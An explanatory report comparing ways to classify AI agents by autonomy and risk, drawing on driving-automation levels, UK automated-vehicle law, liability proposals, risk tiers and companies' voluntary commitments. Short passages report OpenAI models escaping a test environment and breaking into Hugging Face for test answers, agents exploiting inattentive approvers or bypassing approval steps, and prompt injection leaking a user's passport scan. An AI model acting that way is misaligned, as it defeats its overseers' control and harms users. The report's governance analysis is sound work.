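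Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament in November that the government would assess whether Singapore eventually needs a national registry of AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). For now, the government's technology agency is building a registry only for public bodies. It will record the agents they deploy and the officers responsible for them.

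## Levels of autonomy, from cars to AI agents

Singapore's framework treats autonomy as one risk factor among several. Other proposals make autonomy the main criterion and give each agent a level, usually from one to five. The idea comes from cars. Engineers have graded driving automation by level since 2014, and Britain has passed a law that moves responsibility from the driver to a company once a vehicle drives itself.

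### Six levels of driving automation

The best-known scale comes from SAE International, a standards body for automotive engineers.

| Level | What the vehicle does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to act |
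| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and stops safely if nobody takes over | Need not respond |
| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions a human driver could manage | Travels as a passenger |

The most important dividing line is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 a human driver must supervise, and from Level 3 the system is driving even if somebody sits behind the wheel. The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advise on law reform, described Level 3 as the most difficult in their 2022 joint report on automated vehicles. At that level, people may stop watching the road but must respond when the car signals them to take over. At Level 4 an unanswered signal is not dangerous, because the car brings itself to a stable stop.

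Levels 3 and 4 both depend on the operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer built the system, such as motorways in daylight or a single town. A driverless taxi that never leaves its town can therefore be at Level 4, although many people assume that only Level 5 vehicles can operate without a human driver.

SAE calls its scale "technical rather than legal". A level reflects what the designers intended, and SAE says no complete set of tests could verify it. The Law Commissions found that even people working in the field disagreed about what each level covered. If a statute excused drivers at "Level 3", a driver's guilt could depend on how the manufacturer had labelled the car. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness where it relies on a provider's account of an agent's purpose.

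### One legal threshold instead of levels

The commissions recommended a legal test that was not tied to any SAE level, and Parliament took the same approach in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Act's rules on authorising vehicles and on drivers' liability do not mention the levels. Instead, the transport secretary applies a "self-driving test". The vehicle must have a feature that its designers intended to drive by itself, and the transport secretary must be satisfied that the feature can do so safely and legally without anyone monitoring the road in order to step in.

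A vehicle passes the test only for particular places and circumstances. The same car might have a motorway feature that needs a qualified person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", and a parking feature that doesn't. The authorisation must list each feature, where it may operate and whether it needs a user-in-charge.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge is generally not liable for how the car drives, so the name is misleading. If the car breaks the speed limit while its motorway feature is on, the person in the seat commits no offence. The company responsible for the vehicle, the authorised self-driving entity, answers to a regulator, which can impose penalties or suspend the authorisation. The person must still insure the car, pay tolls and make sure children wear seat belts.

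This immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The car must therefore make its request easy to notice, allow enough time, keep driving safely in the meantime and stay safe if nobody responds. If it fails to stay safe when nobody responds and an offence results, the person keeps the immunity. For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act provides for licensed operators, who must detect and deal with problems on the way. Under an earlier statute, from 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

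The scheme has no track record yet. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. It opened a consultation on the draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on 17 June. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the final text should go to Parliament in 2027. The draft holds vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Passenger services need a separate permit, and those in London also need the consent of the local transport authority. According to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), no company had launched such a service in Europe by October.

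### Five roles for an agent's user

Feng and colleagues grade AI agents by what is left for the user to do. They name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

At Level 1 the employee is the operator. She plans the trip and searches for flights herself, and the agent helps when she asks, for example by summarising hotel reviews. It may suggest a search, but it doesn't act without her approval, and it avoids choices that depend on her preferences.

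At Level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. She picks the hotel because she knows the city, while the agent compares flights. Each can see the other's progress, and she can change the agent's shortlist or take over its browser at any point.

At Level 3 she becomes a consultant. The agent plans the trip and does most of the work, but asks for her preferences along the way, such as whether she would accept a 6 a.m. departure for a lower fare. She can pause it and request changes, but may no longer be able to take over and book the trip herself.

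At Level 4 she only approves. The agent chooses the flight and the hotel, and consults her when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, such as pay. She can set the conditions in advance, such as requiring it to ask before spending more than €300. A Level 3 agent would ask what sort of hotel she wants, while a Level 4 agent asks her to confirm the one it has picked.

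At Level 5 she is an observer. The agent books everything and finds another way if a payment fails or a hotel is full. She can read its activity log, but her only control is an emergency off switch.

The same model with the same tools could power all five versions. Feng and colleagues illustrate the same point with a research report on the economic effects of generative AI, keeping the model, tools and working environment constant and changing only the user's role. A higher level is not necessarily better. They consider Level 1 well suited to expert work where mistakes have serious consequences, and Level 4 to work with many minor decisions.

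They are much more cautious about Level 5. They think its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors can build up over many steps with nobody to correct them. They see a better case for it where human intervention demonstrably makes the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment that protects the outside world. Such an environment is hard to guarantee, as OpenAI found when its models escaped a test environment in July 2026. When Feng and colleagues sorted existing systems in June 2025, they put Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, OpenAI's Operator at Level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at Level 3 and the coding agent Devin at Level 4. Their examples of Level 5 were two research projects.

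### A certificate for the highest permitted level

A developer's statement that its agent always asks before paying is weak evidence that it does. Feng and colleagues therefore propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. An outside body would issue them, which could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluator METR, or a company.

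The developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would then run private tests. If the agent passed, the body would issue a certificate that other developers, and even other agents, could read before working with the agent. This would help them avoid combining agents that work badly together. A team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would find it hard to steer or audit.

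Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI system stands by to help. Suppose an agent must arrange 90 of 100 test trips correctly to pass. It first works alone and manages 72. In the second round, the helper may approve or reject its actions, and the agent manages 85. In the third, the agent may also ask the helper about preferences, and it manages 94. The agent is at Level 3, because that is the least help it needs to pass. Evaluators can save time by starting at the level they expect the agent to have.

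This test mixes autonomy with competence, which the rest of the proposal is meant to separate. An agent that acts entirely alone but books the wrong hotel a third of the time would fail the first round, so it would not be rated Level 5. The issuer would also have to check whether the agent can get past its approval step, for example by giving it an urgent task and an approver who doesn't answer. Feng and colleagues present their procedure as a sketch, and the private tests could include such a check.

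A certificate would become invalid when the agent's specifications or environment changed. If the travel agent gained access to the company's expenses database, its developer would have to apply again, though a minor update could go through a faster review. This is stricter than the EU's AI Act, under which only a "substantial modification" can require a new assessment. It would also burden developers who change their agents every few weeks. Feng and colleagues do not propose that the law require certificates.

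### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Levels could also help a court decide who has to compensate a victim. Smakman, Soder and colleagues suggested this in a 2024 workshop paper, *An Autonomy-Based Classification*. A 2025 policy brief of the same title, which Interface wrote with the Ada Lovelace Institute, develops the idea.

Their subject is tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation without having a contract with whoever caused the harm. In most cases the victim must show that the other party failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. This is difficult to show when an agent caused the harm. Suppose the employee tells her agent to get her to Vienna as cheaply as possible, and it cancels a stranger's hotel reservation through a flaw in the booking site. She did not ask for this and the developer did not expect it. A court could blame her for a vague instruction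 or the developer for an agent that took it too literally.

Interface proposes that courts consider who was able to control the agent. Its five levels differ from those of Feng and colleagues because they also consider the range of the agent's functions and how freely it can reach outside tools and websites. At the lowest levels, the user decides when and how the agent acts, so liability stays largely with the user. At Level 5, the agent decides most things, and more of the liability falls on the developer. "Developer" here includes both the firm that made the model and the firm that built software around it. Interface would often hold them jointly responsible, so that the victim would not have to find out whose part failed.

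The brief is inconsistent about who is responsible at Level 3. According to its summary, responsibility begins to shift to developers at Levels 3 and 4, but the main text leaves Level 3 with the user and shifts liability away only at Levels 4 and 5. Many disputes would probably concern Level 3 agents, which do most of the work but consult someone. Interface also considers strict liability, under which a developer would pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. It thinks this would not suit Levels 1 to 3, might suit Level 4 if the built-in checks were too weak, and might suit Level 5.

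The British precedent supports the proposal less than Interface suggests. The brief describes the 2024 Act as using a classification based on levels of autonomy, but the Act has a single threshold, which the government applies to each feature. The brief also says that users of agents should be liable when they are "in charge", as in the Act, but the Act protects the user-in-charge, as Interface itself explains elsewhere. The principle that responsibility should follow control does not depend on these details. However, agents lack the official check that makes it reasonable to excuse the person in the driving seat.

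Interface recognises this gap. It argues that, since no authority has approved the agent, users must take more care in choosing one and developers must give them better information. It also warns that people could deploy the most autonomous agents carelessly if they expected the developer to pay for everything, so it argues that neither side should ever be fully "off the hook". That is sensible, but it makes the level one piece of evidence about reasonable care, so a company could not determine its liability in advance from the level alone.

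### Roads and toolkits

A self-driving car has one task, and although it may meet an endless variety of situations, it responds to all of them by steering, accelerating, braking and signalling. The AI travel agent might book a train today and file expenses tomorrow, once somebody connects it to the payroll system. Interface concedes that cars work in a "somewhat bounded domain" and leaves open what an agent's equivalent of steering and braking would be.

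Roads change more than this contrast implies. The Law Commissions counted 14 changes to the Highway Code, Britain's official rules for road users, between 2016 and 2019, and concluded that regulators must keep monitoring automated vehicles after approving them. The Act therefore allows the government to suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a vehicle commits a traffic offence or no longer passes the test. Feng and colleagues address a similar problem for agents by limiting their certificate to the tools and environment that the issuer tested.

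Both answers narrow what the approval covers, and in this respect the British statute may be a better model for agents than the SAE scale. A regulator could approve the travel agent to book trains with a stored card up to a set amount, and require a separate approval before it handled expenses. This would be practical only for an agent with a few fixed tools, as would an inventory of an agent's actions.

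A single job can also involve several levels. The employee might plan her route jointly with the agent and then let it pay on its own. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) allocates liability by the type of interaction that led to the harm, rather than by a fixed level for the agent. Yao distinguishes pure tool use, collaborative planning and "autonomous drift". Ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings would still govern pure tool use, and for collaborative planning Yao draws on how courts treat people who act together. A court would not have to assign one level to the whole product, but it would have to reconstruct the interaction between user and agent, which requires good logs.

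### Autonomy without much power

The most serious objection to autonomy scales is that they do not measure how much damage an agent can do. An AI travel agent that checks timetables all night without supervision, and can only write its findings to a file, is at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Another works at Level 2, closely alongside an employee, but has her passport scan, her email account and the company's credit card. The Level 2 agent is clearly more dangerous, because while she is looking at hotels, a malicious web page could trick it into sending her passport scan to a criminal before she notices.

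Feng and colleagues would not dispute this. They distinguish autonomy from "agency", which depends partly on the tools an agent has, and describe adjusting each as a separate way to govern agents. They intend their scale to inform a risk assessment, along with other facts. The objection therefore applies mainly to lawmakers who would base duties on the autonomy level alone.

Interface's scale is less exposed to this problem because it includes access to tools and websites in the level. But an agent's properties can then suggest different levels. The second travel agent's wide access suggests a high level, while its user follows every step, which suggests a low one. Interface gives no rule for weighing these properties. Other proposals score capability, generality and autonomy separately before combining them.

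### Approvals that nobody reads

The scales also assume that people perform the roles they are given. If the employee stops reading what she approves, as IMDA warns reviewers may, her Level 4 agent works much like a Level 5 agent. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" among their open questions and offer no solution. They add that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit her inattention to get risky actions approved. An agent may also fail to recognise which actions are important enough to ask about. Feng and colleagues consider a Level 4 agent that needs only one simple approval to carry out a dangerous task about as risky as a Level 5 agent that needs none.

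Tying liability to an agent's level could make the problem worse. Interface expects that developers facing more liability at Level 5 would build agents with real control points, such as approval of payments. But a developer could get the same legal benefit more easily by adding many confirmation boxes, which would lower the agent's nominal level and shift the blame to a user who had stopped reading them. Interface replies that developers should also provide safeguards for cases in which human oversight falls short, drawing on research into how people interact with computers. A court that took this seriously would have to ask whether a normal user could have understood the request and had time to consider it.

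The British rules for cars already require something similar. A person's constant attention does not help a car qualify as self-driving, and when the car needs help, it must give a noticeable warning and cope if the person fails to respond. An agent can usually cope with a lack of response more easily than a car on a motorway, because it can wait. If it is booking the flight to Vienna, the fare may rise in the meantime, but the agent avoids buying the wrong ticket.

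## Proposals that combine several properties into one risk class

An agent's autonomy is a poor guide to the damage it can do, so several proposals also rate other properties. A regulator then has to turn these ratings into one set of duties. It could keep the ratings separate as a profile, count how many are high, or calculate a score. There is a worked-out proposal for each method.

### Four ratings side by side

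Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents from 0 to 5 on four properties. The autonomy scale adapts the SAE levels for cars. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the agent can pursue, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its user dictates | Has no goal | Can do no task |
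| 1 | Automates a single task | Pursues one goal directly | Masters one task, such as one game |
| 2 | Automates several tasks while the user stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a longer sequence of actions | Masters a group of related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks but needs the user for critical decisions | Splits a goal into simple subgoals | Works in several fields that need different skills |
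| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Works in most fields of human thought |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | Does every cognitive task a human can |

The remaining property, efficacy, is the agent's ability to affect its surroundings. It depends on how much the agent can change and where it acts. In a simulated environment, such as a computer game, someone can usually reset the consequences. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people, as a chatbot does when somebody follows its advice. In a physical environment, it moves objects itself.

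| What the agent can change | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it only observes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A substantial amount | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Almost everything | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Waymo's self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality. It drives without a human driver but can ask remote staff for help, and its effects on traffic are physical and hard to reverse. It has to balance safety, speed and comfort, but it can only drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older language model that could operate a computer, gets 3, 3, 4 and 3 for the same properties, in the same order.

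Each rating informs a different regulatory decision. Autonomy indicates how closely someone must watch the agent. Periodic review may be enough at level 1, while level 4 may call for continuous monitoring and a way to override the agent. Efficacy indicates how much harm the agent could do, and so how strict the safety requirements should be. Goal complexity indicates how hard it is to check the agent's work. A tester can compare an agent's summary with a human one, but judging a long-term plan that balances several aims may require tools for examining the model's internal workings. Generality indicates whether one sector's regulator can oversee the agent. Transport authorities can oversee the Waymo car largely by themselves, but no single authority covers everything that Claude can do.

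Adding up the ratings would lose this information. The car would score 14 and Claude 13, although the car mainly needs safety engineering and Claude needs rules that work in many fields.

The efficacy scale fits office agents badly because none of its three environments (simulated, mediated and physical) really covers acting directly through other software. An agent that deletes a company's live database needs no human intermediary, touches no physical object and is not working in a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude level 3 partly because it can act directly through other software. They describe the matrix as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale or reversibility could improve it. Reversibility, one of the factors in Singapore's framework, would help most here.

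An agent's profile on the four properties has no consequences until somebody decides which combinations matter. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest one, arguing that full autonomy is undesirable unless an agent's effects are wholly contained and its abilities are limited and well aligned with what people want. They do not convert profiles into risk tiers, and they acknowledge that researchers still have to develop reliable ways to measure the properties. A new tool can quickly change an agent's profile, so they recommend reassessing agents regularly in each deployment.

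### A count of strong properties

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) does set out tiers, which the institute wants governments to make legally binding. The tier depends mainly on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can perform tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Financial trading bots are an example.
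- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system must do so across a broad range of tasks.

| Tier | Which systems | Duties for training | Duties for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
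| RT1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including simulated attacks with and without access to the system's internals |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | National authorities must approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | The developer's national authority must approve a safety and security plan in advance | National authorities must certify a mathematical proof that the system meets requirements such as controllability, cybersecurity and an off switch that nobody can remove |
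| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ operations for training, or more than 10²⁰ a second when running | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is in RT1 because it outperforms people at one narrow task but is neither general nor autonomous. OpenAI's GPT-3 was also in RT1, since it could discuss almost anything but was often wrong. The institute put OpenAI's later model, o3, in RT2 because it combines generality with expert-level reasoning. An agent that runs on a leading 2026 model and works unattended for hours probably has all three properties and would belong in RT3.

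The training duties make this scheme much clearer than the other two about inappropriate development. A developer would need official approval before training an RT3 system, even if it didn't plan to sell it. This requirement would probably have covered the internal prototype that broke into Hugging Face. The prototype's status under the EU's AI Act is disputed. The authority could at least have asked OpenAI how it would isolate its tests, though an official might have missed the same escape route the company did.

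However, the duties are hard to apply on time because a developer must register or seek approval before training, when nobody can yet measure how autonomous or intelligent the system will be. The institute does not explain how to predict this. The RT4 limit is easier to apply because a developer can estimate computing power in advance.

Counting also creates a sharp cutoff between strong and weak. A system that falls just short of strong on all three properties would be in RT0 and have no duties, while AlphaFold would need an audit in every country where people can use it. The count leaves out permissions, so an agent's tier would stay the same if a company gave it the password to the company's bank account.

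*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes the same five tiers but with softer duties for some of them. In RT1, the duties depend on the system's risk and use. In RT3, the developer needs a safety case (an evidence-backed argument that the risk stays within set limits) rather than a mathematical proof. Aguirre is affiliated with the institute but writes in a personal capacity.

### Whether to hold back systems strong in all three

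Aguirre wants governments to prevent developers from building systems that combine all three properties at or above the level of top human experts, at least until developers can show that such systems are controllable. He argues that people are so effective because they combine the three properties, and that a machine that did the same could replace people instead of assisting them, work faster and copy itself. The Future of Life Institute adds that such a system could deceive people and make long-term plans, and would by default try to preserve itself and acquire resources. It argues that no company has shown how to control one.

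Aguirre and the institute call the alternative "Tool AI", meaning AI that people can reliably control. It usually lacks at least one of the properties. For example, a narrow system could diagnose cancer, and a general adviser could answer scientists' questions without being able to act on its own. Aguirre expects such tools to provide nearly all the benefits that people want from AI. Waiting unnecessarily would delay the remaining benefits, but a loss of control might be permanent.

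Aguirre would also use liability law, which legislators could change faster than they could set up a licensing agency. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, while a developer whose system clearly lacked one property could return to ordinary fault-based liability. This would give companies a financial reason to leave a property out, for instance by making a very capable general system get approval before it acts.

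Critics can reasonably object that RT3's licensing requirement amounts to a ban. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre concedes that formal proofs of this kind work for "quite short programs and simple properties". The institute expects AI to make such proofs much easier. Even so, someone would have to define "controllable" mathematically, and a proof would only be as good as that definition. Legislators should know that the requirement would likely keep such systems off the market for years, though Aguirre would probably not mind that.

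The same chapter also acknowledges that holding back would delay cures for diseases. How long the delay would be depends on whether tools can provide almost everything, and the evidence that they can is mostly examples such as AlphaFold.

Another objection is that a country with strict standards would fall behind its rivals. The institute replies that an uncontrollable system would endanger the country that built it more than any adversary could. That reply will only persuade governments that already believe the system would be uncontrollable. A government that trusts its own engineers would still want to be first, so Aguirre's plan depends on an agreement, with strong verification, between the United States and China.

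The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent* rejects the picture of AI underlying these proposals. It argues that AI is a tool, and that it is a mistake to see it as an agent that could take power from people. The Hugging Face break-in makes that argument harder to accept as a reason for lighter rules. But OpenAI's models broke in to get test answers, so the incident supports stricter control of training and testing more than the prediction that such systems will seek power.

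The computing cap has a more practical problem, which is that it stays fixed while the field changes quickly. At 10²⁷ operations, it is a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and when Aguirre proposed it in March 2025, no developer had trained a model with that much computing. Epoch AI, a research group, identifies xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above even 10²⁶, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The forum page *My picture of the present in AI* gives a rough estimate of about 10²⁷, possibly a bit more, for two newer models, Mythos and Spud. If that is right, the cap would now prohibit some of the leading models. Aguirre also concedes that better algorithms could make a lower limit necessary, or make computing power largely irrelevant.

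### Twelve scores inside an organisation

A company that builds its own agents needs to compare them with one another, and the question of human-level AI hardly matters for most of those agents. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) offer such companies a scoring sheet in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. All three work at the Responsible AI Institute, a membership organisation. The institute has a commercial interest in the subject, since its *From AI Ambition to AI Assurance* advertises TrustX as a way to get independent checks and "trust badges".

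An assessor gives the agent 1, 2 or 3 points on each of twelve factors. The last column shows the scores for a decision-support agent, which answers questions from staff such as doctors or bankers and leaves the decision to them.

| Factor | 1 point | 3 points | Decision-support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No live oversight | 1 |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole organisation | 2 |
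| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Carries out transactions | 1 |
| System reach | One internal system | Other domains or outside systems | 1 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The whole organisation or the public | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 1 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 |
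| Control authority | Works alone | Directs many other agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or highly valuable data | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Does not combine data | Combines data across sessions or infers new facts | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Tightly limited outputs | Several tools or outside routes | 1 |

The scores total 17 and average 1.42. An agent is high-risk if any factor scores 3, or if it is at the highest of Feng and colleagues' five user-role levels. It is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and low-risk if every score is 1. The decision-support agent is high-risk because of its data score, despite its low average.

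As the rule is written, an agent's highest score alone determines its risk class, although Liu and colleagues say that averaging helps to separate medium from low risk. An agent can average 1.5 only if at least one factor scores 2 or more, and that score already makes it medium-risk or higher.

The tier determines which precautions the organisation should take. Low-risk agents need documentation, basic human oversight and logs. Medium-risk agents also get limits on their behaviour, an off switch and closer monitoring. For high-risk agents, the framework recommends outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators. The board may also have to approve deployment. All these precautions are voluntary.

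Under this strict rule, Liu and colleagues rated four of seven typical kinds of agent high-risk, three medium-risk and none low-risk. They rated even a tool that only suggests the next line of code medium-risk, although the framework's own guide to coding assistants places such a tool in the low tier. They acknowledge that the rule could discourage useful products, and mention the voice technology that British hospitals adopted despite its high-risk features. But they argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

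### What a total can hide

A small example makes their reply easier to assess. Suppose a company scores three agents on four factors. The first permanently deletes old backups after an employee approves each batch. The second drafts offers for the sales team and updates customer records. The third books meeting rooms.

| Agent | Autonomy | System reach | Data sensitivity | Reversibility | Total | Highest score |
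|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup cleaner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Sales assistant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Room booker | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

If the company treats totals up to 6 as low risk, 7 to 9 as medium and 10 or more as high, the backup cleaner is low-risk. Its three low scores keep the total down even though nobody can undo its mistakes. Under the highest-score rule it is high-risk, and the company has to review it properly.

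The highest-score rule also has a weakness. It puts the sales assistant, which has moderate risks on every property, in the same tier as the room booker, which has a moderate risk on only one. The total is more informative here. A company could use both rules, letting the highest score set a minimum tier and a high total raise it. ARC seems designed to do this, but its threshold for the average is too low to have any effect.

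Neither rule deals well with factors that are dangerous only together. Sensitive data, for example, is much more likely to leak if the agent can also send messages to outsiders. ARC's decision-support agent has the maximum score for data and the minimum for ways the data could leave, yet it is in the same tier as an agent with the maximum for both. The Future of Life Institute's count accounts for combinations, because its tiers become stricter as strong properties coincide, but it treats every pair alike. A system that is autonomous and general gets the same tier as one that is general and intelligent, although the second may be unable to act by itself.

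Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile preserves all the combinations, so a regulator could write a rule for the dangerous ones. For example, the regulator could require human approval for any agent with high autonomy and high efficacy, whatever its generality. This takes more work than adding or counting, and the regulator has to know which combinations are dangerous. Still, it is probably the best approach for binding rules, because a company could see which property to change to avoid a duty.

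### Whether two assessors would reach the same tier

Liu and colleagues do not report any test in which different people scored the same agent. Their published scores illustrate typical agents, and they list subjective scoring as a main limitation.

Liu and colleagues give their example transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, 1 point for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. Under the scoring sheet, an agent with full authority to carry out transactions gets 3, which would make this agent high-risk instead of medium-risk. They may have had a more restricted agent in mind, but another assessor could easily disagree, and under the highest-score rule a single disagreement can change the tier.

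Tests of similar methods give mixed results. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and were within one level of each other on 96.7%. That is fairly good agreement for scores that will be averaged, but it is less reassuring for ARC, where the difference between 2 and 3 can decide whether an agent needs outside validation.

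The chance of wrongly placing an agent in the high tier grows with the number of factors, because a single 3 is enough to put it there. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, and an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on any one factor. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong 3 among twelve factors is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Using fewer factors or getting a second opinion on every 3 would reduce this error.

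Assessors also need to see the same evidence. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge how well developers had engineered 30 publicly available agents, which is related to rating their risk but not the same. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 agents got the same level. When the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 agents got the same level. So a regulator that wants consistent tiers should specify which documents, logs and test results every assessor must examine.

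A classification scheme should also specify when to repeat the assessment. Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* describes payment agents that began by flagging unusual transactions for a person to review. Because the agents worked well, banks and payment companies relaxed the confirmation requirements and connected them to more systems. Each change seemed reasonable, but together they made the agents high-risk while their owners still supervised them as cautious pilot projects. ARC therefore calls for reclassifying an agent whenever its authority, tools or access to data change materially.

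## What AI companies did with their voluntary commitments

The leading AI companies have made voluntary promises to governments since 2023, so there is now a record of how they behaved. The White House negotiated one set that year, and the British and South Korean governments announced another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Several companies have also written safety frameworks that sort their own models into something like private risk tiers. In 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its framework, while OpenAI held back a finished model that fell short of the company's own standards.

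### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

- have insiders and outsiders attack models to find their dangers, which is called red-teaming
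- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly what models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
- study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
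- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The red-teaming commitment already covered some of the dangers of agents. Companies were to examine how models use tools and whether they can control physical systems or copy themselves. But the commitment applied to "major public releases", so it would not have covered the internal prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

A company that broke a commitment faced no penalty. O'Brien and Miller noted in a July 2023 Associated Press report that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

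The Seoul commitments went further. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in AGORA's archive of policy documents, lists 16 original signatories, including most of the large American developers, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it could not develop or deploy the model at all.

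This promise covers dangerous development as well as dangerous products. Companies also agreed to assess risks before and during training, but only "as appropriate". The text sets no penalty either, and companies may change their approach if they publicly explain why. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the commitments left each company to define its own.

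Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether the company follows it. The evaluator METR's list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included at least ten of the 16 original signatories by early 2025.

### How 16 companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure how well the 16 companies complied with the eight White House commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got one point for an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

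The companies' average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Companies without audio or image models got full marks |
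| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government non-public information |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Helping with society's problems | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
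| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

There are two figures for model weights because Wang and colleagues report the score of Palantir, a data-analysis company, inconsistently. They include it among the companies that scored zero, but their detailed results give it 100%. Protecting model weights is the worst-kept commitment with either figure.

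The study's main limitation is that companies get no credit for conduct they do not disclose. Only the public-reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still get a low score. The problem is greatest for model weights, because describing defences in detail may help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they note that at least one company met each of the security indicators, which suggests that others could disclose more.

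Some scores may also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse material.

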